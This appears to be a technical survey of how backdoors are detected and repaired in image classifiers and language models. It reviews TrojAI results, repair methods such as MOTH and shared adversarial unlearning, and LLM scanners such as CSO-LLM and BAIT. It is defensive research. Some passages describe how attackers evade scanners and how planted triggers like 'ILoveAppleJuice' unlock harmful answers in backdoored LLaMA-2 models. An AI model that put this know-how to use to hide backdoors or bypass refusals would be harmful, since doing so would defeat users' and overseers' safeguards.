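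UNICORN's high success rates show that it can reach the target class, but a defender also has to know whether it could reach the other classes as easily. This matters more when the conversion is flexible, because a learned φ can make many different changes look small. The condition on internal features seems to account for much of UNICORN's success rate. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed it in tests on another network, EfficientNet-B0, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94.25 to 64.56 percent.

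### Results from the TrojAI program

The TrojAI program tested detectors on models that the participating teams hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and they call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

They report two scores. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing yields 0.5. The cross-entropy measures the quality of the detector's stated probabilities, and lower is better. Always answering "50 percent" gives 0.69. These are the results for image classifiers and object detectors, with the cross-entropy in brackets:

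| Round | Purdue team | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
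| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |

The Purdue and SRI scores are consistently high. Indiana's detector ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than if it had assigned every model a probability of 50 percent, so some of its predictions must have been both confident and wrong.

The high scores aren't due to the distance gap alone, since the Purdue team's methods included EX-RAY, the filter for natural triggers, as well as K-Arm. The program's list of inversion results also includes SRI's scores of 1.00 in two rounds on agents trained by trial and error, although the SRI method described for those rounds doesn't explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

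Several assumptions behind trigger inversion proved weak for object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. An attacker can train a detector to respond only to a patch with the exact trigger pattern. Searches for such specific triggers often produced patches that worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Ordinary adversarial patches can work on clean detectors more than 50 percent of the time, so success rates alone couldn't distinguish backdoored detectors from clean ones.

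There were also too many possible searches. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours per model, while the tenth round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN first selects the most suspicious pairs of source and target classes, then restricts the recovered patch to polygons. It uses the detector's confidence as well as the success rate to tell backdoors from ordinary adversarial patches. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. Its average accuracy across 594 models from two rounds was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification.

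Reese and colleagues list limits of trigger inversion that largely match the premises above. The method assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the feature space, and it can be less effective when several triggers lead to one class or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. It also needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. They recommend combining it with other detection methods.

### What a scan without an alarm means

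The value of a negative result depends on which kinds of backdoor the attacker might have used. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor. On the CIFAR-10 networks with 2 by 2 patches that Xu and colleagues tested, Neural Cleanse missed 5 of 50 backdoors and flagged none of the clean networks. If all backdoors were of this kind, a negative result would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 10 percent to about 1 percent. With the input-aware backdoors, Neural Cleanse flagged no networks, backdoored or clean, so the chance would stay at 10 percent.

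The attacker chooses the type of backdoor, and the defender usually doesn't know it. Attackers who control training can also make the gap shrink or disappear. Wang, Mei and colleagues saw FeatureRE's accuracy fall from 98 to 65 percent on models trained to evade it. Finding no gap is therefore evidence that a model is clean only if the defender has independent reason to think any backdoor would have produced one.

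## Does repairing the model push the target class back?

A defender who suspects a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of training a new one. Most repairs use fine-tuning, which continues training briefly on a small set of clean images, often about 5 percent of the original training data. A defender who knew the trigger could stamp it on these images, keep the correct labels and train the model to ignore it. Without the trigger, the defender can use adversarial perturbations in its place, assuming that some of them use the same shortcut as the trigger.

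In the earlier linear example, the shortcut is the weight of 8 on the trigger feature v. Fine-tuning on perturbed images that have a high v and their true labels lowers this weight, because it pushes those images toward the wrong class. The table shows how lowering the weight affects a trigger of size 2, assuming u is spread evenly between 3 and 7 and the universal distance to the other classes stays at 7.

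| Weight on v | Inputs on which the trigger works | Universal distance to the target class | Distance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 1.70 | 5.30 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.60 | 4.40 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 4.37 | 2.63 |
| 0 | 0% | 7.00 | 0 |

At a weight of 2.5, the trigger fails on every input, but half of the gap remains. Testing the original trigger would give the same result on this model as on one with no shortcut. Once the trigger stops working, it no longer sets an upper bound on the universal distance, but the distance need not grow, because a different pattern of the same size may still reach the class.

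### Progressive Backdoor Erasing

Mu and colleagues based their repair method, Progressive Backdoor Erasing, on their observation that untargeted attacks often end in the target class. The full version needs no clean images, only the poisoned training set:

1. Draw a random sample of training images, some of which may be poisoned.
2. Run an untargeted attack on each image in the sample.
3. Fine-tune the model on the perturbed images, with the labels they had before the attack.
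4. Fine-tune it again on the unperturbed images to recover accuracy.
5. Run all training images through the original and the repaired model and compare the class scores. Poisoned images should change most, because the repaired model responds less to the trigger.
6. Take the images whose scores changed least as the new sample, and repeat from step 2.

The first rounds keep 10 or 20 percent of the training images, and later rounds keep up to 70 percent. A defender who already has clean images runs steps 2 to 4 once.

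The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 before and after repair. Every method except the one in the last column had a clean set.

| Backdoor | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Progressive Backdoor Erasing | The same, without a clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 6.53% | 0.83% | 1.09% | 11.30% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 11.31% | 0.63% | 0.93% | 1.16% |
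| Faint stripes | 98.96% | 4.14% | 1.79% | 1.39% | 1.76% |
| Input-aware | 99.24% | 8.77% | 99.24% | 1.12% | 1.12% |
| WaNet (warp) | 99.50% | 12.80% | 99.50% | 0.46% | 0.86% |

With a clean set, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its original value. Neural Cleanse, which fine-tunes on a pattern it has recovered, did nothing against the two backdoors without a fixed pattern. Without a clean set, the patch was the hardest case. Mu and colleagues explain that a few poisoned images are enough to plant this backdoor, and their filter doesn't remove all of them.

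Plain fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations account for only the last 3 to 12 percentage points. The perturbations mattered much more on Tiny ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning left the patch working on 99.26 percent of images and the warp on 77.45 percent. With Progressive Backdoor Erasing, those figures were 1.65 and 5.32 percent.

These results don't show that the perturbations worked by using the shortcut. Even in the WaNet experiment on CIFAR-10, the model assigned many perturbed images to classes other than the target. One could test the explanation by fine-tuning one copy of the model on perturbed images that reached the target class and another on those that didn't. The results also don't show how far the target class moved, because Mu and colleagues measured attack success and accuracy, not distance.

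In the extended version by Niu and colleagues, fine-tuning gradually turns into ordinary adversarial training as the backdoor fades. This should make every class harder to reach, so the target class could move farther away without becoming less of an outlier.

In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues replace the untargeted attack with a targeted one, which they found to be a better substitute for the trigger. They don't know the backdoor's target, so they perturb each image toward the wrong class with the highest score. As in the earlier example with frogs, this may be an ordinary neighbor instead of the target class. They leave the backdoored network unchanged and train only one added layer, which is meant to filter out the trigger's features. The shortcut therefore remains in the later layers, and the repair works only as long as the added layer blocks everything that would activate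 the shortcut.

### Perturbations that fool both models

Wei argues that a repair needs to remove only the adversarial examples that fool the original and repaired models into the same wrong class. If the repaired model still assigns a triggered image to the target class, that image is one of these examples, because the original model assigns it to the same class. A perturbation that fools only the repaired model, or fools the two models into different classes, is irrelevant to the backdoor.

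This tightens the bound on the trigger's success described earlier:

R_backdoor ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adversarial

Each R is a share of the images from non-target classes. R_backdoor is the share that the trigger sends to the target class, and R_adversarial is the share that the model misclassifies under some permitted perturbation. R_sub includes an image on which the trigger worked in the original model only if some permitted perturbation makes both models predict the same wrong class. It includes any other image if some permitted perturbation makes the model misclassify it. As before, the permitted perturbations must include the trigger.

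Wei's method, shared adversarial unlearning, alternates between two steps:

1. For each clean image, run five steps of PGD to find a perturbation that fools both models and makes their predictions agree. It may change each pixel value by at most 0.2.
2. If the original model assigns the perturbed image to a wrong class ỹ, train the repaired model to give ỹ a lower probability by minimizing −log(1 − p_ỹ). At the same time, train it on the clean image so that it stays accurate.

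Step 2 penalizes only the class that the original model predicts, so the repaired model can avoid the penalty by predicting either the correct class or a different wrong one.

The next table compares this method with I-BAU, an earlier repair that trains the model to resist a universal perturbation. The last column shows how many triggered images the model classified correctly after shared adversarial unlearning.

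| Dataset and backdoor | Attack success before | After I-BAU | After shared unlearning | Correct after shared unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 95.03% | 1.21% | 1.53% | 88.81% |
| CIFAR-10, blended picture | 99.92% | 13.99% | 6.14% | 64.89% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 98.26% | 63.36% | 1.27% | 88.54% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 100% | 98.31% | 0.53% | 51.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended picture | 99.71% | 92.96% | 0.06% | 25.27% |
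| Tiny ImageNet, input-aware | 98.85% | 56.12% | 0.33% | 42.29% |

Wei points out that I-BAU assumes one trigger works on every image, which would explain why it does poorly against input-aware backdoors. It doesn't explain why I-BAU barely affected the patch backdoor on Tiny ImageNet, since the same patch does work on every image.

After the repair on Tiny ImageNet, the blended picture trigger almost never produced the target class, but the model classified only 25.27 percent of the triggered images correctly, compared with 50.30 percent of clean images. The trigger still disrupts many predictions because the repair accepts wrong answers other than the target class.

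Shared adversarial unlearning worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei attributes the failure to the size of the warp. Its largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, and the method searched only for perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 0.2. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a white patch also exceeds this limit, and the method removed the patch backdoor on both datasets.

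### Enlarging the distances directly

*Model Orthogonalization*, by Tao, Liu and colleagues, makes the distance between classes the goal of the repair. It defines the distance from class a to class b as the size of the smallest change that makes the model classify images of a as b. This distance covers only one source class, unlike the universal distance. It also depends on direction, since getting planes classified as deer may take a smaller change than the reverse.

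Their method, MOTH, hardens one pair of classes at a time:

1. Choose the pair whose distances seem likely to grow most.
2. Search for a small pattern that turns a into b and, at the same time, one that turns b into a.
3. Stamp both patterns on images of the classes they start from, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model.
4. Repeat with another pair until accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

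Hardening both directions together matters because the boundary between two classes can otherwise move back and forth. When Tao and colleagues hardened one direction at a time, the distance from plane to deer shrank for a while as the distance from deer to plane grew.

The distances were measured with Neural Cleanse, which searched for a pattern that works on 90 percent of 100 images. The table gives the average over all pairs of classes in models trained normally, without a planted backdoor. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. NAD (Neural Attention Distillation) is a repair that trains the model to match a teacher network's internal features.

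| Model | Original | After Neural Cleanse's repair | After NAD | After MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 53.49 | 60.57 | 55.80 | 109.70 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 60.67 | 67.40 | 62.04 | 121.64 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 61.14 | 52.87 | 45.08 | 92.93 |
| Network in Network, SVHN | 64.63 | 65.76 | 59.36 | 131.39 |
| ResNet32, SVHN | 55.11 | 60.04 | 53.68 | 160.65 |

MOTH roughly doubled the average distance while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. The other two repairs hardly changed the distance and sometimes reduced it. *DECK* (2022), which hardens models against "pervasive" backdoors, found the same contrast. It raised the average distance from 26.24 to 44.64, while Neural Cleanse, NAD and a third repair, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, increased it by less than 2 percent on average.

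These results show that training a model with a standard repair doesn't automatically move its classes apart. Neural Cleanse and NAD may still move a backdoor's target class. As Tao and colleagues note, these repairs should remove planted backdoors and have little effect on models without them. An average over all pairs would also hide the movement of a single class.

MOTH's gains may look larger than they are, because it trains against patterns similar to those the measurement searches for. A hardened model could resist the patterns that Neural Cleanse finds and still have smaller ones that a better search would reveal. Tao and colleagues also measured distances with ABS, which they considered a reasonable alternative, but a search unlike the one used in training would be a stricter test.

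On 59 models with planted backdoors from the fourth TrojAI round, MOTH used 5 percent of the training data and reduced the average attack success rate from almost 100 percent to 1 percent. The best of three other repairs reduced it to 26.75 percent. Neural Cleanse's repair eliminated only 7 of the 59 backdoors. These triggers work on one source class, and the smallest pattern that its search recovers may be a natural one instead of the attacker's.

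Hardening also helps a detector, because a planted backdoor stands out more when the ordinary classes are farther apart. The best detector in that round had wrongly flagged 32 clean models. After Tao and colleagues hardened these models, it flagged only 6 of them and still caught the same backdoored models. In one of the six, two road signs differed only by an arrow, and hardening increased the distance between them from 1,842 to 3,964. That is still close to the size of a planted trigger, 4,215, so there is a limit to how far training can push some classes apart.

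A larger class distance does not protect against perturbations made for single images. On a CIFAR-10 network, MOTH doubled the average distance but left robustness to PGD unchanged. Tao and colleagues expect this because individual images can still lie close to a boundary.

### New perturbations after the trigger fails

Abad and colleagues tested whether a repaired model still has alternative triggers. They repaired models with NAD and with BAN, a 2024 method that fine-tunes the model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons. After each repair, they tried the original trigger, then searched, one image at a time, for perturbations that reach the target class by moving along the backdoor direction. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

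| Backdoor | Search before repair | Trigger after BAN | Search after BAN | Trigger after NAD | Search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.78% | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended picture | 99.53% | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 100% | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-aware | 92.36% | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

After the repairs, the original triggers in most cases succeeded about as often as chance. But Abad and colleagues conclude from the search results that the backdoor itself survived.

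The search results after repair, like those before it, have no baseline from a clean network, even in the appendix. If the search also reached the target class for 80 percent of images in a clean network, the repairs would have left little or none of the weakness. If it reached the class for only 20 percent, most of the weakness would have survived.

This comparison depends on the perturbation limit, which Abad and colleagues don't state for the repaired models. Their main search before repair allowed 32/255, while their appendix gives 8/255 as the default. The input-aware results suggest they used 32/255, because ordinary targeted PGD on the unrepaired network reached only 22.34 percent at 8/255. A limit of 32/255 leaves a lot of room for ordinary adversarial examples.

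If the limit was the same before and after repair, the target class became harder to reach. With the patch backdoor, for example, the success rate fell from 99.78 percent to 80.88 percent after BAN and to 63.38 percent after NAD. Without the clean baseline, one can't tell whether the repair is partial or complete.

Following the backdoor direction doesn't show whether repair pushes the target class back. The method scales this direction to length 1, which discards how far the trigger moves the features. After a successful repair, the trigger might barely move them, yet the search could still follow the remaining direction. The search also rewards a higher score for the target class, so it can succeed through that class's ordinary features. Abad and colleagues suggest that the final layer of a repaired model still gives the target class a large weight along the direction. Measuring that weight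 before and after repair would test this more directly.

They also tried the idea behind adversarial fine-tuning on their own perturbations. They made alternative triggers with a limit of 8/255, fine-tuned the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and tested the triggers again. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was still 97.70 percent for the patch backdoor, 99.28 percent for WaNet and 95.73 percent for the blended picture. It was 17.76 percent for the input-aware backdoor, but a new search with a limit of 32/255 reached 73.75 percent.

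Mu and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced attack success to about 1 percent, which seems to contradict these numbers, but they tested the attacker's trigger, while Abad and colleagues tested perturbations made for individual images. Removing one fixed association is much easier than making a network robust to every small perturbation. Abad and colleagues' unlearning procedure also lasted only five passes through the data, with triggers on a tenth of the images. A clean network might well remain just as vulnerable after such brief training.

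The results of these tests are therefore weak evidence about the universal distance. MOTH can double class distances without improving robustness to PGD, so a repaired model could still fail most of the tests even if it has no small universal perturbation left.

### Measuring a repair

An adequate test would measure the universal distance to every class before and after the repair, with the same norm, success threshold and search. The invented figures below show why testing with the original trigger alone, whose mask has a size of 16, isn't enough.

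| Model | Success of the original trigger | Distance to the target class | Median distance to the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100% | 12 | 53 |
| Repair A | 0% | 14 | 53 |
| Repair B | 0% | 30 | 110 |
| Repair C | 0% | 52 | 54 |
| Never backdoored | 0% | 51 | 53 |

All three repairs disable the trigger. After repair A, another pattern smaller than the trigger still works on nearly every image. After repair B, an attack needs a much larger pattern, but the target class is still far closer than the others. Only repair C returns the target class to about the distance found in a clean model.

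The clean models should go through the same repair, because fine-tuning can change all the distances even when there is no backdoor to remove. Testing several clean models would show how much the distances vary between training runs. Using more than one search would reduce the risk of mistaking a failed search for a successful repair, particularly if the repair trained the model against one of those searches. Per-image attacks would also be useful if the tester aimed them at every class, with the same limit, in both repaired and clean models.

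## Does the same hold for language models?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A search for adversarial perturbations can change a pixel slightly, but it can only keep a token or replace it with another. The natural measure of a text perturbation's size is therefore the number of tokens it adds, and a universal perturbation is a short string that works on almost any input.

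Part of Wang and colleagues' inequality carries over to language models. If a three-token trigger works on nearly all inputs, the universal distance to its target is at most three tokens. As before, the distance gap depends on how many tokens the other outputs need. Distances in text are small whole numbers, so ties are likely.

Added words can also change a text's meaning. Appending "magnificent" to a hostile film review makes it more positive, so a model that responds to the word isn't clearly wrong.

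### Searching without small steps

Trying every string is impractical, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token strings. Gradients help only indirectly, because they show how to shift the numbers that represent a token, and the shifted numbers usually don't match any token.

Reese and colleagues describe two methods from the TrojAI program that get around this. PICCOLO replaces an unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. It then tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words, without trying to recover the exact trigger. DBS searches among weighted mixtures of tokens and forces each mixture toward a single token gradually, because doing so from the start would leave the optimizer stuck on tokens that don't work.

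The table shows the AUC of the inversion methods in TrojAI's text rounds.

| Round | Purdue team | Indiana University | SRI International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Summary round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
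| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

These scores show that the detectors could separate backdoored models from clean ones, but not that the target was closer than other outputs, because PICCOLO's result depends on the model's sensitivity to particular words.

### A target class in text: CSO-LLM

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models used as classifiers. The model reads a text and an instruction, such as "What is the sentiment of this review?", and answers with one label from a fixed list. A defender can then search, for each label, for a string that pushes the model toward that answer, as Neural Cleanse does with patterns in images.

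For a class t and a candidate string z, the first part of their objective is

M_t(z) = average of [ p(s | x, i, z) − p(t | x, i, z) ]

over clean texts x from every other class s, where i is the instruction and p the model's probability for a label. M is −1 if the model is certain of class t for every text.

Minimizing M alone mostly finds words typical of the class. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small language model, on film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" with "positive" as the target. The trigger worked on every test review. Yet among some 30,000 single tokens, "seriously" ranked only 830th toward the positive class, far behind words such as "Effective". They therefore added a penalty:

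J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z)

C_t(z) = average of cos( φ(x, i, z) − φ(x, i), φ(x′, i) − φ(x, i) )

Here φ gives the model's features in an intermediate layer, and x′ is a real text of class t. The first difference is the shift that z causes, and the second points from the original text to x′. A string like "magnificent" gets a high penalty because it moves the features toward those of real positive reviews, while the trigger moves them in a different direction.

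| Token | M | C | Rank by M | Rank with the penalty (λ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 6 | 6,854 |
| blast | 0.472 | 0.267 | 8 | 786 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

At this λ, a difference of 0.04 in C counts as much as the whole range of M, from −1 to 1, so the ranking depends mainly on how little a token resembles the class. EX-RAY made a similar comparison for images after the search had finished, whereas this penalty guides the search.

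The search keeps the 20 best single tokens, extends them one token at a time in every order, and stops when the score hardly improves. With two classes, it flags a model if the best strings for either class have an average margin (−M) above 0.9. With seven classes, it tests whether one class's margin is an outlier.

### Short and long triggers

Li and colleagues tested two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen3 on SST-2, a two-class set of film reviews, and on seven topics from Yahoo! Answers. They planted either the one-token trigger "mb" or the three-token "Tell me seriously" and trained ten models per condition. One of their baselines was UAT, a search for universal adversarial triggers that replaces tokens using an approximation of the loss.

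The table shows how many trigger tokens appeared in the recovered strings for models poisoned with mislabeled texts at the higher of two rates.

| Model and dataset | "mb": CSO-LLM | "mb": UAT | "Tell me seriously": CSO-LLM | "Tell me seriously": UAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, SST-2 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Qwen3-4B, SST-2 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
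| Flan-T5-small, SST-2 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Flan-T5-large, SST-2 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Yahoo | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-4B, Yahoo | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Flan-T5-small, Yahoo | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

UAT usually recovered the short trigger in three of the four SST-2 models but rarely the long one. This is likely because "mb" works alone, while "seriously" without the rest of the long trigger leaves most reviews in their original class. A search that changes one token at a time gains more at first from ordinary positive words.

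Li and colleagues' own search without the penalty shows the same contrast. For Qwen3-4B on Yahoo, it found "mb" in all ten models but only 8 of the 30 tokens of the longer trigger. These counts may include a copying error, because the same ones appear for Qwen3-4B on SST-2 and Flan-T5-small on Yahoo.

The penalty mattered even more for detection. On Yahoo with Qwen3-4B, the full search detected nine or ten of the ten backdoors in each condition and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty, it detected none and flagged all ten clean models. PICCOLO detected at most one of ten, although Li and colleagues had adapted it to their models and changed some of its settings.

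The full search took 1,400 minutes for one Qwen3-0.6B model on SST-2. A faster version that directly searches the numerical representations of tokens took 20 minutes. It can detect a backdoor but can't identify the trigger, because the representations it finds may not match any words.

### Strings that resemble the trigger

A text search can also return near-copies of the trigger. In an earlier version of the method, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, found "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" ranked just behind "Tell me seriously" in one model. They don't report how often the variants worked as triggers, so the strings may reflect what the model learned or only a bias in the search.

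Another test in *CSO-LLM* measured such spillover directly. It used "fabulous magnificent", two words the penalty discourages, as the trigger for the positive class. Neither version of the detector found any of the ten backdoors. But 20 other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", also worked as triggers, with a median success rate of 42 percent and a maximum of 73 percent. In models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the same words had a median success rate of 13 percent and a maximum of 34 percent.

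This is the clearest sign in text that planting one trigger can make it easier for other triggers to reach the same class. But the effect concerns words with a similar meaning, and the comparison doesn't include a clean model.

### When the output is free text

A chatbot can produce any string, so a defender has no short list of classes to compare. The closest counterpart to a target class is a fixed sentence that the attacker has trained the model to output whenever the trigger appears. A defender must then search for both the trigger and the sentence. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs* reports that the objective oscillates severely during such searches, which keeps them from converging on either.

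BAIT, a scanner from 2025, avoids looking for the trigger and reconstructs the target sentence instead. Suppose the target is "Michael! He is the best!". BAIT works roughly as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts without the trigger.
2. Force the model's answer to begin with a chosen token, such as "Michael".
3. Average the probabilities of the next token over all the prompts, and follow the most likely continuations.
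4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if one continuation stays highly probable whatever the prompt.

A clean model would continue "Michael" differently for different prompts. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the backdoored model keeps giving the same sequence high probability once it has the first token. During poisoning, it learned to predict each target token from the tokens before it as well as from the trigger.

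Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five searches that tried to recover both trigger and target. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same averages for 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's 2024 round.

BAIT can succeed without a small universal distance. It intervenes in the output, and the continuation could be very stable even if only a long and unusual input produced the first token. However, BAIT needs the backdoor to produce a fixed sentence. *bi-GRPO* (2025) planted a backdoor that gives a different harmful answer to each request, and BAIT classified the model as clean. BAIT also failed in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input rather than particular words.

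### The 2024 search for jailbreak triggers

A backdoor's target can also be a kind of behavior. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest with five versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. The organizers had trained each one to refuse harmful requests unless they were followed by a secret string. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible across all requests. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

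| Planted trigger | Score without any string | Score with the trigger | Best score among the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 |
| a string of digits and punctuation | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.77 | −7.52 | −7.33 |

One entrant, Krystof Mitka, found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. The winning team, TML, found a string for the apple juice model that shared no token with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. No other entry in the contest outperformed a planted trigger.

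As with images, a string can therefore match the trigger's effect without resembling it. But the successful string may not have worked through the backdoor. Other strings can break the refusals of models without backdoors, and the contest didn't include such a model for comparison.

The contest also provides little evidence about whether an ordinary search can find triggers. The two best teams compared the five models' token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input, and looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most. For four of the models, TML used this comparison to narrow a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. A defender with a single suspicious model couldn't make this comparison. The third team searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, and its total score was −20.4, compared with −33.4 for the winners.

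In the earlier Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants knew the target sentences and had to find the exact prompts that produced them. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-based searches recovered only about 16 percent of these prompts, no better than sampling random sentences.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspicious model at all. It compares the model's weights with those of a trusted reference and asks which token the changes affect most. For token k and a weight matrix that changed by ΔW, the basic quantity is

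σ(k) = | ΔW · x(k) |

where x(k) is the representation of the token at that layer in the original base model. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method subtracts the average score from clean fine-tuned models and divides by the standard deviation. It then takes each token's highest standardized score across the early layers and names the top-ranked word or word fragment.

The planted backdoors made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. The output varied with the question, so a scanner like BAIT had no fixed sentence to reconstruct. The method still identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

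The method depends on the changes that training left in the weights, not on a small distance to the target, and attackers can disguise those changes. When Khilar added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method identified neither of the two triggers tested, although both backdoors still worked every time. The changes to the weights it examines are also not essential to the backdoor. After Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values, the trigger still worked on 97 percent of prompts.

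### Has anyone measured the gap?

The nearest thing to a measurement is a comparison that Li and colleagues made between the backdoored Flan-T5-small model and a clean one. These are the lowest values of M that they found with three tokens and no penalty:

| Model | Toward "positive" (the backdoor's target) | Toward "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | −0.9990 | −0.9874 |
| Clean | −0.9967 | −0.9836 |

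No review can contribute less than −1 to these averages, so each string must have moved at least 98 percent of the reviews. Three tokens are therefore enough to reach either class in either model. The best single token left M at 0.064 or higher in all four cases, so at least 6 percent of the reviews didn't change class, and one token isn't enough. At a 98 percent threshold, the universal distance is two or three tokens for both classes, with or without the backdoor, so these distances can differ by at most one token. The trigger ranked 1,892nd among the three-token strings.

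The one-token trigger is more likely to show a gap in distance between the classes. In Flan-T5-small models trained on SST-2 with 1 percent mislabeled texts, "mb" worked every time, so the target class is one token away. If the negative class still takes two or three tokens to reach in those models, the target class is closer. Li and colleagues don't report the shortest string for each class. Their search adds tokens until the score stops improving and then compares margins, and without the penalty it can reach a high margin for any class.

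With the penalty, the backdoor's target usually stands out. Li and colleagues have therefore measured a narrower gap, the difference between classes in how far a string can push texts toward them without using their ordinary features. For models that write free text, none of these studies compares the shortest input that produces the attacker's output with the shortest inputs that produce other outputs. A distance gap in these models is therefore still an assumption behind trigger searches, though BAIT and Khilar's method do not rely on it.
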